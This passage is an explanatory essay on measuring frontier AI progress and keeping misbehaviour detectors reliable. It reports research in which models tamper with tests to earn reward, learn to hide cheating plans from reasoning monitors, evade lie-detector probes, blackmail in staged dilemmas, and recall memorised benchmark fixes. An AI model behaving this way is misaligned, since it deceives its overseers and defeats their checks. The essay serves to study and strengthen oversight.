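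Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks such tricks make loss a poor basis for a limit. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but considers pretraining loss harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Both can be right, because an honest developer's loss curve is a good indicator of progress, but a limit has to work on developers who want to keep going.

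Companies can also get different figures without cheating. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models read the same file, and the negative logarithms add up to 900 for each. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses are 0.90 and 0.75, and the second model appears to be years ahead. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that an adjustment would not be hard.

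### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the figures, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss: it does not reflect reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing the mix of training data or the format of the evaluation text, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

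Kaplan illustrated the first drawback by comparing loss with scores on Anthropic's capability index. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply. The GPT-4o and o1 figures match those in The Rupture Brief.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
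| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The two companies measure loss on different code, so their losses can't be compared. Among OpenAI's models, o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. If OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model, or on closely related ones, the whole difference came from later training. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Loss still mattered among models without heavy training in reasoning, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points.

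The gap is probably smaller than the index shows, because much of the index rests on tests of coding and mathematics, the subjects that reinforcement learning improves most. The full 15.5 points may be right for a danger such as hacking, which depends on those skills, but the gain was probably smaller for persuasion or long-term planning.

Mowshowitz had already drawn a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph. Pretraining loss hardly fell in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training. The loss then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Anyone relying on loss alone would have had a clear warning in 2026 but no warning of reasoning models.

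Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on loss would leave untouched. The analysis predicts a model's score on a public capability index from its loss and its release date:

index score = a + b × loss + c × date

Models with the same loss still improved by 6.9 points a year (the value of c). The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would continue under a limit (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the pace, if closed models behave the same way. The real effect could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and talent into everything else.

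Kaplan warns that this shift towards reinforcement learning could be the more dangerous path. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that gains from reasoning are easier to monitor, provided developers don't train the written reasoning itself. But the essay also says that this monitoring is becoming less reliable, and that enough training on very hard goals can teach a seemingly well-behaved model to bend its reasoning to reach them. A limit on loss alone would not restrict how much of that training developers do.

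Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the disagreement is partly about which measure should come first. Kaplan would combine several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz calls loss a good candidate for one of several metrics and wants every leading developer to publish it. How loss changes from one of a company's models to the next is informative even if nobody can compare losses between companies.

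*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that large pretraining runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track, and that their results are roughly predictable. Regulators lose some of this advance notice when progress comes from sources other than large pretraining runs.

### Capability indexes and changes in slope

A capability index includes the effects of reinforcement learning because it scores the finished model. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, which uses item response theory to put benchmarks and models on a common scale. A model can therefore get a score without being tested on every benchmark, and new benchmarks can replace those that have become too easy. Anthropic's version adds the company's internal benchmarks. Both versions place Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

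Combining many tests protects an index only against errors that are independent across tests. If each of 40 tests has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, their average has an error of about 1.6 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because every developer practises on the same kinds of coding problem, the error is about 5.6 points, and adding more tests of the same sort hardly reduces it. An index is therefore hard to inflate by training on one benchmark, but easier to inflate by training on a style of task that most of its benchmarks share.

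Evaluators can use an index as an alarm by watching how fast its scores rise. If AI begins to speed up its own development, scores should rise faster, whichever abilities are involved. Epoch AI found that the growth of the best score on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that the growth of time horizons accelerated by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, so they reflected a new training method and not necessarily AI doing research. Evaluators can use this kind of alarm to detect faster progress, but they still have to investigate the cause.

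A change in the rate of progress also takes time to recognise. Anthropic introduced its index in its safety evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. That model scored well above the earlier trend, but a single high score can mean either a one-off jump or the start of faster progress. For example, if scores had been rising by 12 points a year and a new model gained 12 points in six months instead of 6, it would take scores from later models to tell which had happened.

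| Months since the old trend ended | Gain on the old trend | Gain after a one-off jump | Gain if the slope has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| 12 | 12 | 18 | 24 |

At nine months, the two explanations' predictions differ by only 3 points. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone was about 7 points wide, so an evaluator might need a year of data to tell the explanations apart. If the pace had doubled, that year would have brought as much progress as two years at the old pace.

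Data from unreleased models can reveal a change in slope sooner. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a one-time jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. Adding the company's internal models made that reading untenable and put the new slope at about 1.9 times the old one. The developer therefore has the earliest evidence for a slope alarm.

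The alarm is also reliable only if a one-point gain represents the same improvement in capability at 150 as at 130. An index's units depend on a statistical model, as IQ points do, and a different but equally reasonable scale could remove a bend in the trend or create one. The agreement between Epoch AI's index and time horizons is only modestly reassuring, because both depend heavily on software and mathematics.

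### Whether one number makes other tests redundant

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collected many models' scores on general benchmarks and used the combination of scores that varied most between models as a measure of overall capability. It compared this measure with scores on safety benchmarks. For many of these, overall capability explained most of the variation, so a developer could present ordinary progress as progress in safety. The paper recommends that safety researchers prefer measures that are only weakly linked to scale.

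A test of a dangerous ability isn't flawed because it correlates strongly with general capability, but it may not be worth running. An obscure task that no developer trains for may measure the same thing as the general capability index, with more noise.

That argument is weaker for the most advanced models. Suppose scores on a hacking test are the sum of general capability and a separate hacking skill, and the hacking skill has a standard deviation of 4. Across all models, general capability might have a standard deviation of 10, so it would explain 100/116, or 86%, of the variation in scores. Among the few leading models, its standard deviation might be only 3, so it would explain 9/25, or 36%. The hacking test would then provide a lot of new information about the models that matter most.

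The link can also weaken over time. When developers improved models mainly by making them larger, almost every score rose together. Reinforcement learning raises some scores more than others. Progress sped up on some metrics, including Epoch AI's index, but not on the neglected WeirdML V2. On the metrics that sped up, reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The WeirdML V2 results are a tentative reason to suspect that the acceleration was concentrated in work that a program can check. Someone who saw only the index would conclude that AI was improving faster at everything.

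An untargeted task adds little information until its scores diverge from the index. Evaluators have to start running it before then, or they will have no earlier trend for comparison.

### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Another approach is to measure what happens inside AI companies. Many people regard AI that improves itself without human oversight as the main danger, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the relevant abilities are getting harder to test directly. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed measuring how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

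The share of research done by AI is easy to misread. If AI did half of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the work would take half as long. If AI did 80%, it would take a fifth as long. The actual speedup would be smaller, because AI also takes time and people have to check its work. A company could therefore report that AI does most of its research when the pace of its progress has barely doubled. Companies also decide what to count as research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* warns that its own figures would shift if developers coordinated to slow down.

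Asking staff is no more reliable. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found the survey evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and asked for more leading indicators.

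Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR then got much closer access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

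The public evidence is the slope of Anthropic's index, which METR estimated had become 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is an illusion. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case the lower figure could be the misleading one. Even the slope of a broad index therefore depends on which developers tuned their models to its component benchmarks.

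METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of the causes add together, a doubling of the pace would include an 80% increase from AI and a 20% increase from everything else, so AI alone would make the pace 1.8 times as fast.

Such distinctions matter when a company has to decide whether it has reached an alarm level. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that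 catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. With errors this large, nobody can establish whether the figure is 1.97 or 2.03, so an alarm level needs a rule for results too close to it to classify.

### Numbers that only the developer can see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. But it also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

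Giving outsiders access is still much better than trusting the developer. Without it, nobody outside Anthropic would have known that the company's private estimate was less certain than its public one. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. But these evaluators will need Anthropic's permission, and it could narrow their access when their findings damage the company.

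The Rupture Brief criticizes OpenAI's essay on perplexity for making no provision for outside checks. In September, Pachocki called for auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards, but the November figures come from OpenAI's own measurements on code that nobody else can read. Publishing the code would not help, because developers could then train on it.

An outside evaluator could bring its own text instead. Ivanov used text newer than every model's training data and corrected for differences in how the models split it into tokens, which made losses comparable across developers. For a closed model, this requires access to the probabilities it assigns after pretraining, which companies don't normally offer. But the measurement could run on secure hardware that hides the model from the evaluator and the text from the developer. Such hardware suits this measurement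 far better than it suits a long hacking test, because the measurement takes a single pass through a text and needs no tools or connection to other machines.

The evaluator would also have to detect an artificially high loss. A little extra training might reveal one, since the loss should fall very quickly if the model had only learned to waste probability on a meaningless token. The evaluator could also compare the loss with the finished model's test results. If the model is far more capable than its loss predicts, either it has had unusually heavy later training or its developer has misreported the loss, and the evaluator should investigate in both cases.

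## Keeping misbehaviour detectors out of training

Loss and capability indexes measure what a model could do, but whether it escapes human control also depends on what it tends to do. Evaluators use misbehaviour detectors to look for worrying tendencies. One kind is a staged temptation, in which, for example, a model working through a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the same engineer is having an affair. Another is a second AI system that reads what the model writes, including its reasoning. A third is a probe, a small classifier that checks the model's internal activity for signs of lying.

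Developers have a good reason to target these scores, because they don't want to sell a model that blackmails people. When a detector flags a model, the developer can train that model until the detector stops flagging it, or discard it and try another approach. Either way the developer ends up with a model that passes, but the pass is much stronger evidence of good behaviour if the developer discarded the flagged model.

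### Discarding a model or training it to pass

Researchers who want to keep detectors out of training support their case with a calculation. Suppose a developer has a list of ideas for training an "aligned" model (one that does what people intend), and 10% of the ideas work. A detector passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer picks ideas at random, trains a model with each, and discards any that fail.

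Of 100 models, 10 would be aligned, and 9 of those would pass. The other 90 would be misaligned, and 9 of those would pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes)

The odds before are 10 to 90 and the ratio is 90 to 10, so the odds after a pass are even.

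Suppose instead that the developer adds a penalty for failing the detector to the training objective, and that the detector is so easy to fool that a slight change would let any failing model pass. Training makes many slight changes in whatever direction reduces the penalty, so misaligned models would probably learn to pass while staying misaligned. If nearly every model passes, the ratio falls to about 1, and the chance of alignment stays at about 10%. This figure depends on a guess about how training behaves, while the 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic.

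Discarding models that fail the detector helps much less if good ideas are rare and the detector is weak. If 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%. Passing seven such detectors with independent errors would raise the chance to 56%, because their likelihood ratios multiply. But if each detector passed 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, fewer than one model in 100 would pass all seven.

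### What retries do to the calculation

Even in the more favourable example, only 18% of models pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes. A developer that has the budget for three full training runs has a 55% chance of getting no passing model, and would then be strongly tempted to train against the detector. Repeating only the last stage of training costs much less, but every attempt would start from the same pretrained model and probably share some of its faults.

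The calculation also assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. Critics find this unrealistic because the ideas come from one research community whose members read each other's work. Alignment may be easy enough that many ideas will work, or so hard that none will. Suppose there is a 20% chance that half the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do. On average, 10% still work, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure makes it more likely that none of the ideas work.

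| Models discarded before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned, if ideas are independent | The same chance, if ideas tend to work or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 6% |

A developer who keeps training models until one passes the misbehaviour detector would get an aligned model only 18% of the time. A pass therefore means little unless the developer discloses how many models failed before it.

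Developers also study what failed and change their methods, rather than drawing blindly from a fixed list. This is sensible, but it gradually adapts their methods to the detector, much as repeated scoring makes a secret test less reliable. If the only effect of the changes is to raise a misaligned model's chance of passing from 10% to 30%, the chance that a passing model is aligned drops from 50% to 25%. If misaligned models pass as often as aligned ones, that chance returns to 10%, its value before testing.

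Discarding models that fail a detector and training against it therefore differ in degree, but the difference is large. Training can use a signal from every answer the model gives, while a discarded model yields a single pass or fail. Machine learning developers routinely choose between models using data kept out of training, and they overfit to it far less than to the training data. The calculation also assumes that the detector is 90% accurate, which would be wrong if misaligned models can recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

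### Which detectors to use up

Some researchers reject a general rule against training on detectors. They argue that all alignment training already relies on proxies. People rate a model's answers, or an AI judge compares them with a list of written principles, and training rewards whatever scores well. A high rating is only a sign of alignment, as is a lie detector finding no lies. On this view, developers must choose which proxies to train on and which to reserve for checking the result.

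Bayes' rule still applies, but the choice of training method can change both the odds before the test and the likelihood ratio. Suppose training on a detector makes it useless as a check but raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. The developer then has a 60% chance of an aligned model on the first attempt, compared with a 50% chance after five or six attempts if the detector is kept out of training. With these numbers, training on the detector is better whenever it raises the share above 50%.

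Nobody knows how often training on a misbehaviour detector would teach a model to fake good behaviour. Such training may work best early on, when the model is too weak to fake and the habits it forms might last. Faking may be easier than changing for a more capable model. A badly chosen detector can even make behaviour worse. For instance, a test that rewards a model for confessing few mistakes favours a model that never confesses over an honest one that occasionally makes mistakes.

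Supporters of training on detectors also hope that if a developer uses several very different detectors, behaving well will be easier to learn than fooling them all. A developer can also respond to an alarm without penalising the behaviour directly, perhaps by fixing the task that rewarded cheating, or by working out which principle the model broke and teaching it that principle. One supporter would use such methods mainly on everyday faults such as shoddy work and cheating at coding tasks. A model caught scheming against its developers should probably not be released.

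Commenters replied that developers need to keep some detector out of training, because otherwise nobody can tell whether training produced good behaviour or well-hidden bad behaviour. Holding back a measurement is standard practice throughout machine learning, and one commenter thought that giving it up would mean admitting the situation was desperate. The same commenter worried that if developers use a model's visible reasoning in training to fix ordinary product problems, that reasoning will no longer provide clear evidence when a model really does scheme.

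The supporter answered that parents don't usually avoid teaching their children good behaviour so that they can test for it later. But parents also see their children in many situations they never prepared them for, and those serve as held-out tests. The supporter agreed that saving some detectors would be good. The remaining disagreement is over how many to save and how different they must be from the ones used in training.

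### Penalising what a monitor can see

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) describes the best-known experiment on training against a misbehaviour detector. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without writing code that worked. A second model monitored the first model's visible reasoning, and training penalised any plan to cheat that the monitor found. The model learned to cheat without making its plan obvious, so the monitor no longer gave a reliable warning. Hiding was probably easier because the monitor saw only the reasoning and not the resulting code.

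Lie detectors have produced more mixed results. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicted facts the model had been given. In one conversation, a finance chief asks a company's AI whether anything unusual has happened, and the AI has been told that the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children. Cundy and Gleave trained a lie-detecting probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They set the reward at 2 for a lie the probe missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it caught. An undetected lie was therefore rewarded more than the truth, as it might be in practice when hurried reviewers prefer a pleasant falsehood.

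When models learned by trial and error from their own answers, they lied less if the probe caught more lies. A model trained with a probe that caught 95% of lies went on to lie in 8% of its answers, while one trained with a probe that caught 57% lied in 93%. The rate of lying dropped abruptly once the probe caught around 70 to 75% of lies.

That threshold is surprisingly high. If the probe catches a share t of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns 2(1 − t) − t on average, or 2 − 3t. This is more than the reward of 1 for telling the truth only when t is below a third. The models lied even when t was much higher, so they had evidently learned which lies the probe would miss.

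Two other training choices greatly affected how often models lied. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from the version it started as, which in this case was mostly honest. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty reduced lying towards zero, while with a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. Models also lied less when they learned from a fixed set of answer pairs instead of their own attempts. Their deception rate stayed below 25% when the probe caught a realistic share of lies, probably because they had less chance to discover what fooled it.

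Even the most deceptive models remained partly detectable. Many of their answers scored just below the alarm threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave advise anyone who trains with a lie detector to keep additional monitoring out of training, so that they can check whether the model has adapted. They tested models with at most 8 billion parameters on a single dataset, and they are unsure whether the method would work for much larger models.

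### Why an accurate detector can still fail

A detector's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to whether training on it is safe. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could earn full marks by tampering with the tests. They penalised the model whenever a monitor flagged tampering, and repeated each experiment ten times with the training data in a different order. Most runs still ended in cheating, whether the monitor was an AI judge or a probe.

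They then built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as the real ones, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a real monitor's mistakes because they follow a pattern, which random mistakes don't. The 90% accuracy in the calculation about discarding models is therefore only meaningful for models that haven't trained against the detector.

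A saved detector gives little protection if it has the same blind spots as the one used in training. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the same answers to three other AI judges that had played no part in training, and their accuracy dropped by 30 to 34%. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that stronger or better-instructed judges might have stayed accurate. Developers who train with an AI judge would be safer saving a detector that works quite differently, such as a probe.

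Researchers disagree about how well probes withstand training. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI's Deception Team expects them to do better than monitors that read outputs. The team argues that a model can't easily rearrange its internal representations to hide a lie, because it needs them to function, and that ordinary training puts less pressure on them than on outputs. The team's own experiments found surprisingly little adaptation to probes. But in the runs by Wong and colleagues, an ordinary penalty was enough to shift the model's internal activity away from what the probe could detect, though only after cheating was already common.

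Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged answers from the training data instead of penalising them, and the shift in internal activity disappeared. Cheating that the probe had missed from the start still spread, because those answers stayed in the data and continued to earn rewards. This is roughly what we would expect from applying the argument for discarding models to single answers. However, dropping flagged answers brought no benefit with an AI judge.

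More careful designs did better on two other tasks. On medical questions, the model agreed with patients' mistaken suggestions only as often as a model that was never rewarded for doing so. On short biographies, a stronger judge with a lower alarm threshold stopped the model from padding its answers with invented facts, though a probe barely helped. Training with monitors can therefore improve behaviour, but no method in the study eliminated cheating without reducing performance. A developer who trains with a monitor still needs a different measurement to find out what the model learned.

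### Training on cases that resemble the test

One of Anthropic's tests puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%.

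Transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate much further, to about 3%, and a set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%. But training on such look-alike cases did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit covering a wider range of situations, so anyone who saw only the scores would have wrongly concluded that the problem was almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

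Training on a very different set of examples did improve the audit results. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI itself is never tempted. With about 3 million tokens of such conversations, the model did as well on the original test as with 85 million tokens of look-alike cases, and it did better in the audit. Using examples unlike the test was not enough on its own. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's written principles, the rate on the original test was 19%, hardly better than before training.

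The same pattern appeared in models that Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on cases resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on cases resembling the test. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of this training, but it is consistent with the controlled experiments.

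According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. Haiku 4.5 trained on the look-alike cases and Opus 4.5 did not, so Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weaker evidence than Opus 4.5's. Outsiders can't recognise this difference unless they know what each model trained on, so a developer that reports a detector's result should also disclose any training on similar material.

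Even the better method involved some targeting. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data, compared them by the resulting scores on the dilemmas, and describe this process as one of the most important parts of the work. Although the advice conversations never resembled the test, the researchers used the test to help choose them. The separate audit is better evidence that the improvement was real, but it will also lose some of its value if developers use it to choose the next dataset.

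FAR.AI's team wants developers to work in a similar way. It argues that a reliable lie detector would turn alignment from a problem with only one chance into an ordinary one, where developers find a failure, correct it and test again. It also says lie detectors are not yet ready to guide training directly. But each round of correction is another retry, so developers would need one detector for daily work and a different, seldom-used one for the final check.

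### Keeping a detector separate in practice

A decision to keep a detector out of training does little good if the training system doesn't implement it. Anthropic accidentally gave the software that assigns rewards access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The same fault affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (chain of thought, the visible reasoning) points out that this was at least the second such accident at the company. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning, mostly near the end of training.

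The effect of these accidents is uncertain. One commenter argued that the affected episodes involved office work, operating a computer and some scientific problems, where the reward should depend only on whether the model completed the task, so the reasoning made no difference even though the reward system could see it. Others answered that an AI grader would naturally mark a model down if its reasoning included a plan to cheat, even if the grader's instructions mentioned only the task.

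OpenAI also found that it had accidentally graded visible reasoning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well the reasoning could be monitored. Redwood Research judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Outside review is useful because the developer has an interest in finding that its detector still works.

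Training can also affect a model's reasoning indirectly. Wong and colleagues cite research suggesting that training a model only on its final outputs can make its reasoning less revealing. Ryan Greenblatt suspects that a similar effect has affected Claude more than the accidents did, because Claude sometimes reasons in its final answer, which is trained directly, and may not distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its answer. Developers may also start training a model on an earlier model's reasoning, which could pass on a habit of leaving things out even if the new model's reasoning is never graded.

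Direct exposure, at least, is easy to look for. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 is almost certain to include at least one, and an inspector who knew what to look for would probably notice it. The earlier fault affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a random sample would need about 30,000 episodes or more for a 95% chance of including one. An automated check would be more practical: the developer could alter only the reasoning in many recorded episodes and test whether the reward changes.

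## How far leaked and targeted tests overstate ability

Keeping tests secret, replacing their questions and holding detectors out of training are worth the trouble only if leaks and targeting distort scores a good deal. If they add only a point or two, evaluators could rely on public tests, which anyone can inspect and rerun, but an alarm level set on a public test means very little if scores are inflated by 10 or 20 points.

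Both views have decent evidence. Much of the disagreement comes from some people asking whether a model has seen the test's items, and others asking whether its developer has trained it on that kind of item. Keeping a test secret prevents the model from seeing its items, but doesn't prevent the developer from training it on similar ones.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems that became a standard part of model announcements after OpenAI released it in August 2024. Each problem comes from a report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix that passes tests it can't see. The original fix and its tests are public, in repositories that many AI developers use for training.

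By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test, OpenAI had at least six experienced software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws.

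In the largest group, 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the report never mentioned. In one problem, the model has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name will fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one original fix repaired three faults in a mathematics library, and the tests cover all three, but the model is told about only one.

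OpenAI also looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, with GPT-5 changing tactics as it went. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the report. Gemini wrote out details of the report and the fix when given only a problem's identification number. Claude reproduced a comment from the original code word for word.

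OpenAI doesn't say how many problems each model remembered, so this check shows that leaks happened but not how much they raised scores. GPT-5 could also see the answers while it asked the questions. A second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, but a good guess based on a hint can still be mistaken for memory. In the published GPT-5.2 example, the hint was that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. A competent programmer could work out most of the fix from that.

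### A ceiling that models passed

The flawed problems offer another way to estimate the distortion. They make up 59.4% of 138 problems, which is 82, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model can pass them fairly, a model that solves everything else should score about 84%. The best score in February was still below that, but scores in Anthropic's system cards soon went well above it.

| Model | Score | Problems failed, out of 500 | Fewest flawed problems it could have passed, out of 82 |
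|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 96 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 57 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 30.5 | 51.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% | 25 | 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 22.5 | 59.5 |

The scores are averages over five runs, so some counts include halves. The last column assumes every failure was on a flawed problem. If a model also failed some sound ones, it must have passed even more of the flawed ones.

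Memory is the obvious explanation. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that Django, a web framework, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. It was certainly relying on memory, but it may not have remembered the test itself, since people who use Django every day might know the parameter too. A model that knows a popular framework this well is better at working on it, but its score will overstate what it can do with a private codebase it has never seen.

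Endor Labs, a security company, made a more direct estimate by running Claude Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks. It judged that the model had cheated on 38, almost always by recalling the published fix, and said that no prompt instruction could prevent this. If the model would otherwise have failed all 38, memory added 19 percentage points to its score. The true figure is probably lower, because the model might have solved some of them anyway. This matters for warnings because tests of hacking ability often use real software flaws whose fixes are public.

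But models can also pass flawed problems fairly. OpenAI called the problems "extremely difficult or impossible", and o3 may have solved some of them at least once in its 64 attempts. A model that studies how a project names its functions will sometimes guess the name that the tests require. Newer models are presumably better at this, so a model could fairly score above the 84% ceiling.

SWE-Bench Pro gives some idea of how much fair guessing can achieve. It is a harder test of the same type, and OpenAI recommended it in February because leaks were much rarer and no model could reproduce a complete original fix. OpenAI then audited this test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best score had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

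Some of the broken tasks are too easy, because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. Excluding those leaves about 23 to 25% of tasks broken, which suggests a ceiling of 75 to 77%. The best score is about 3 to 5 points above the ceiling on Pro, compared with 12 points on Verified. We would expect this if models can pass some flawed tasks fairly on both tests but remember more of the answers on Verified. The evidence is weak, because the two audits used different methods and chose problems differently.

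A better testing setup can explain part of the rise in scores, but not the part above the ceiling. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independent results, notes that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the software around the models, the test environments and the limits on how much a model could write. Such changes help a model finish sound problems, but they don't reveal what an unreasonable test requires unless they also let the model find the answer during the run.

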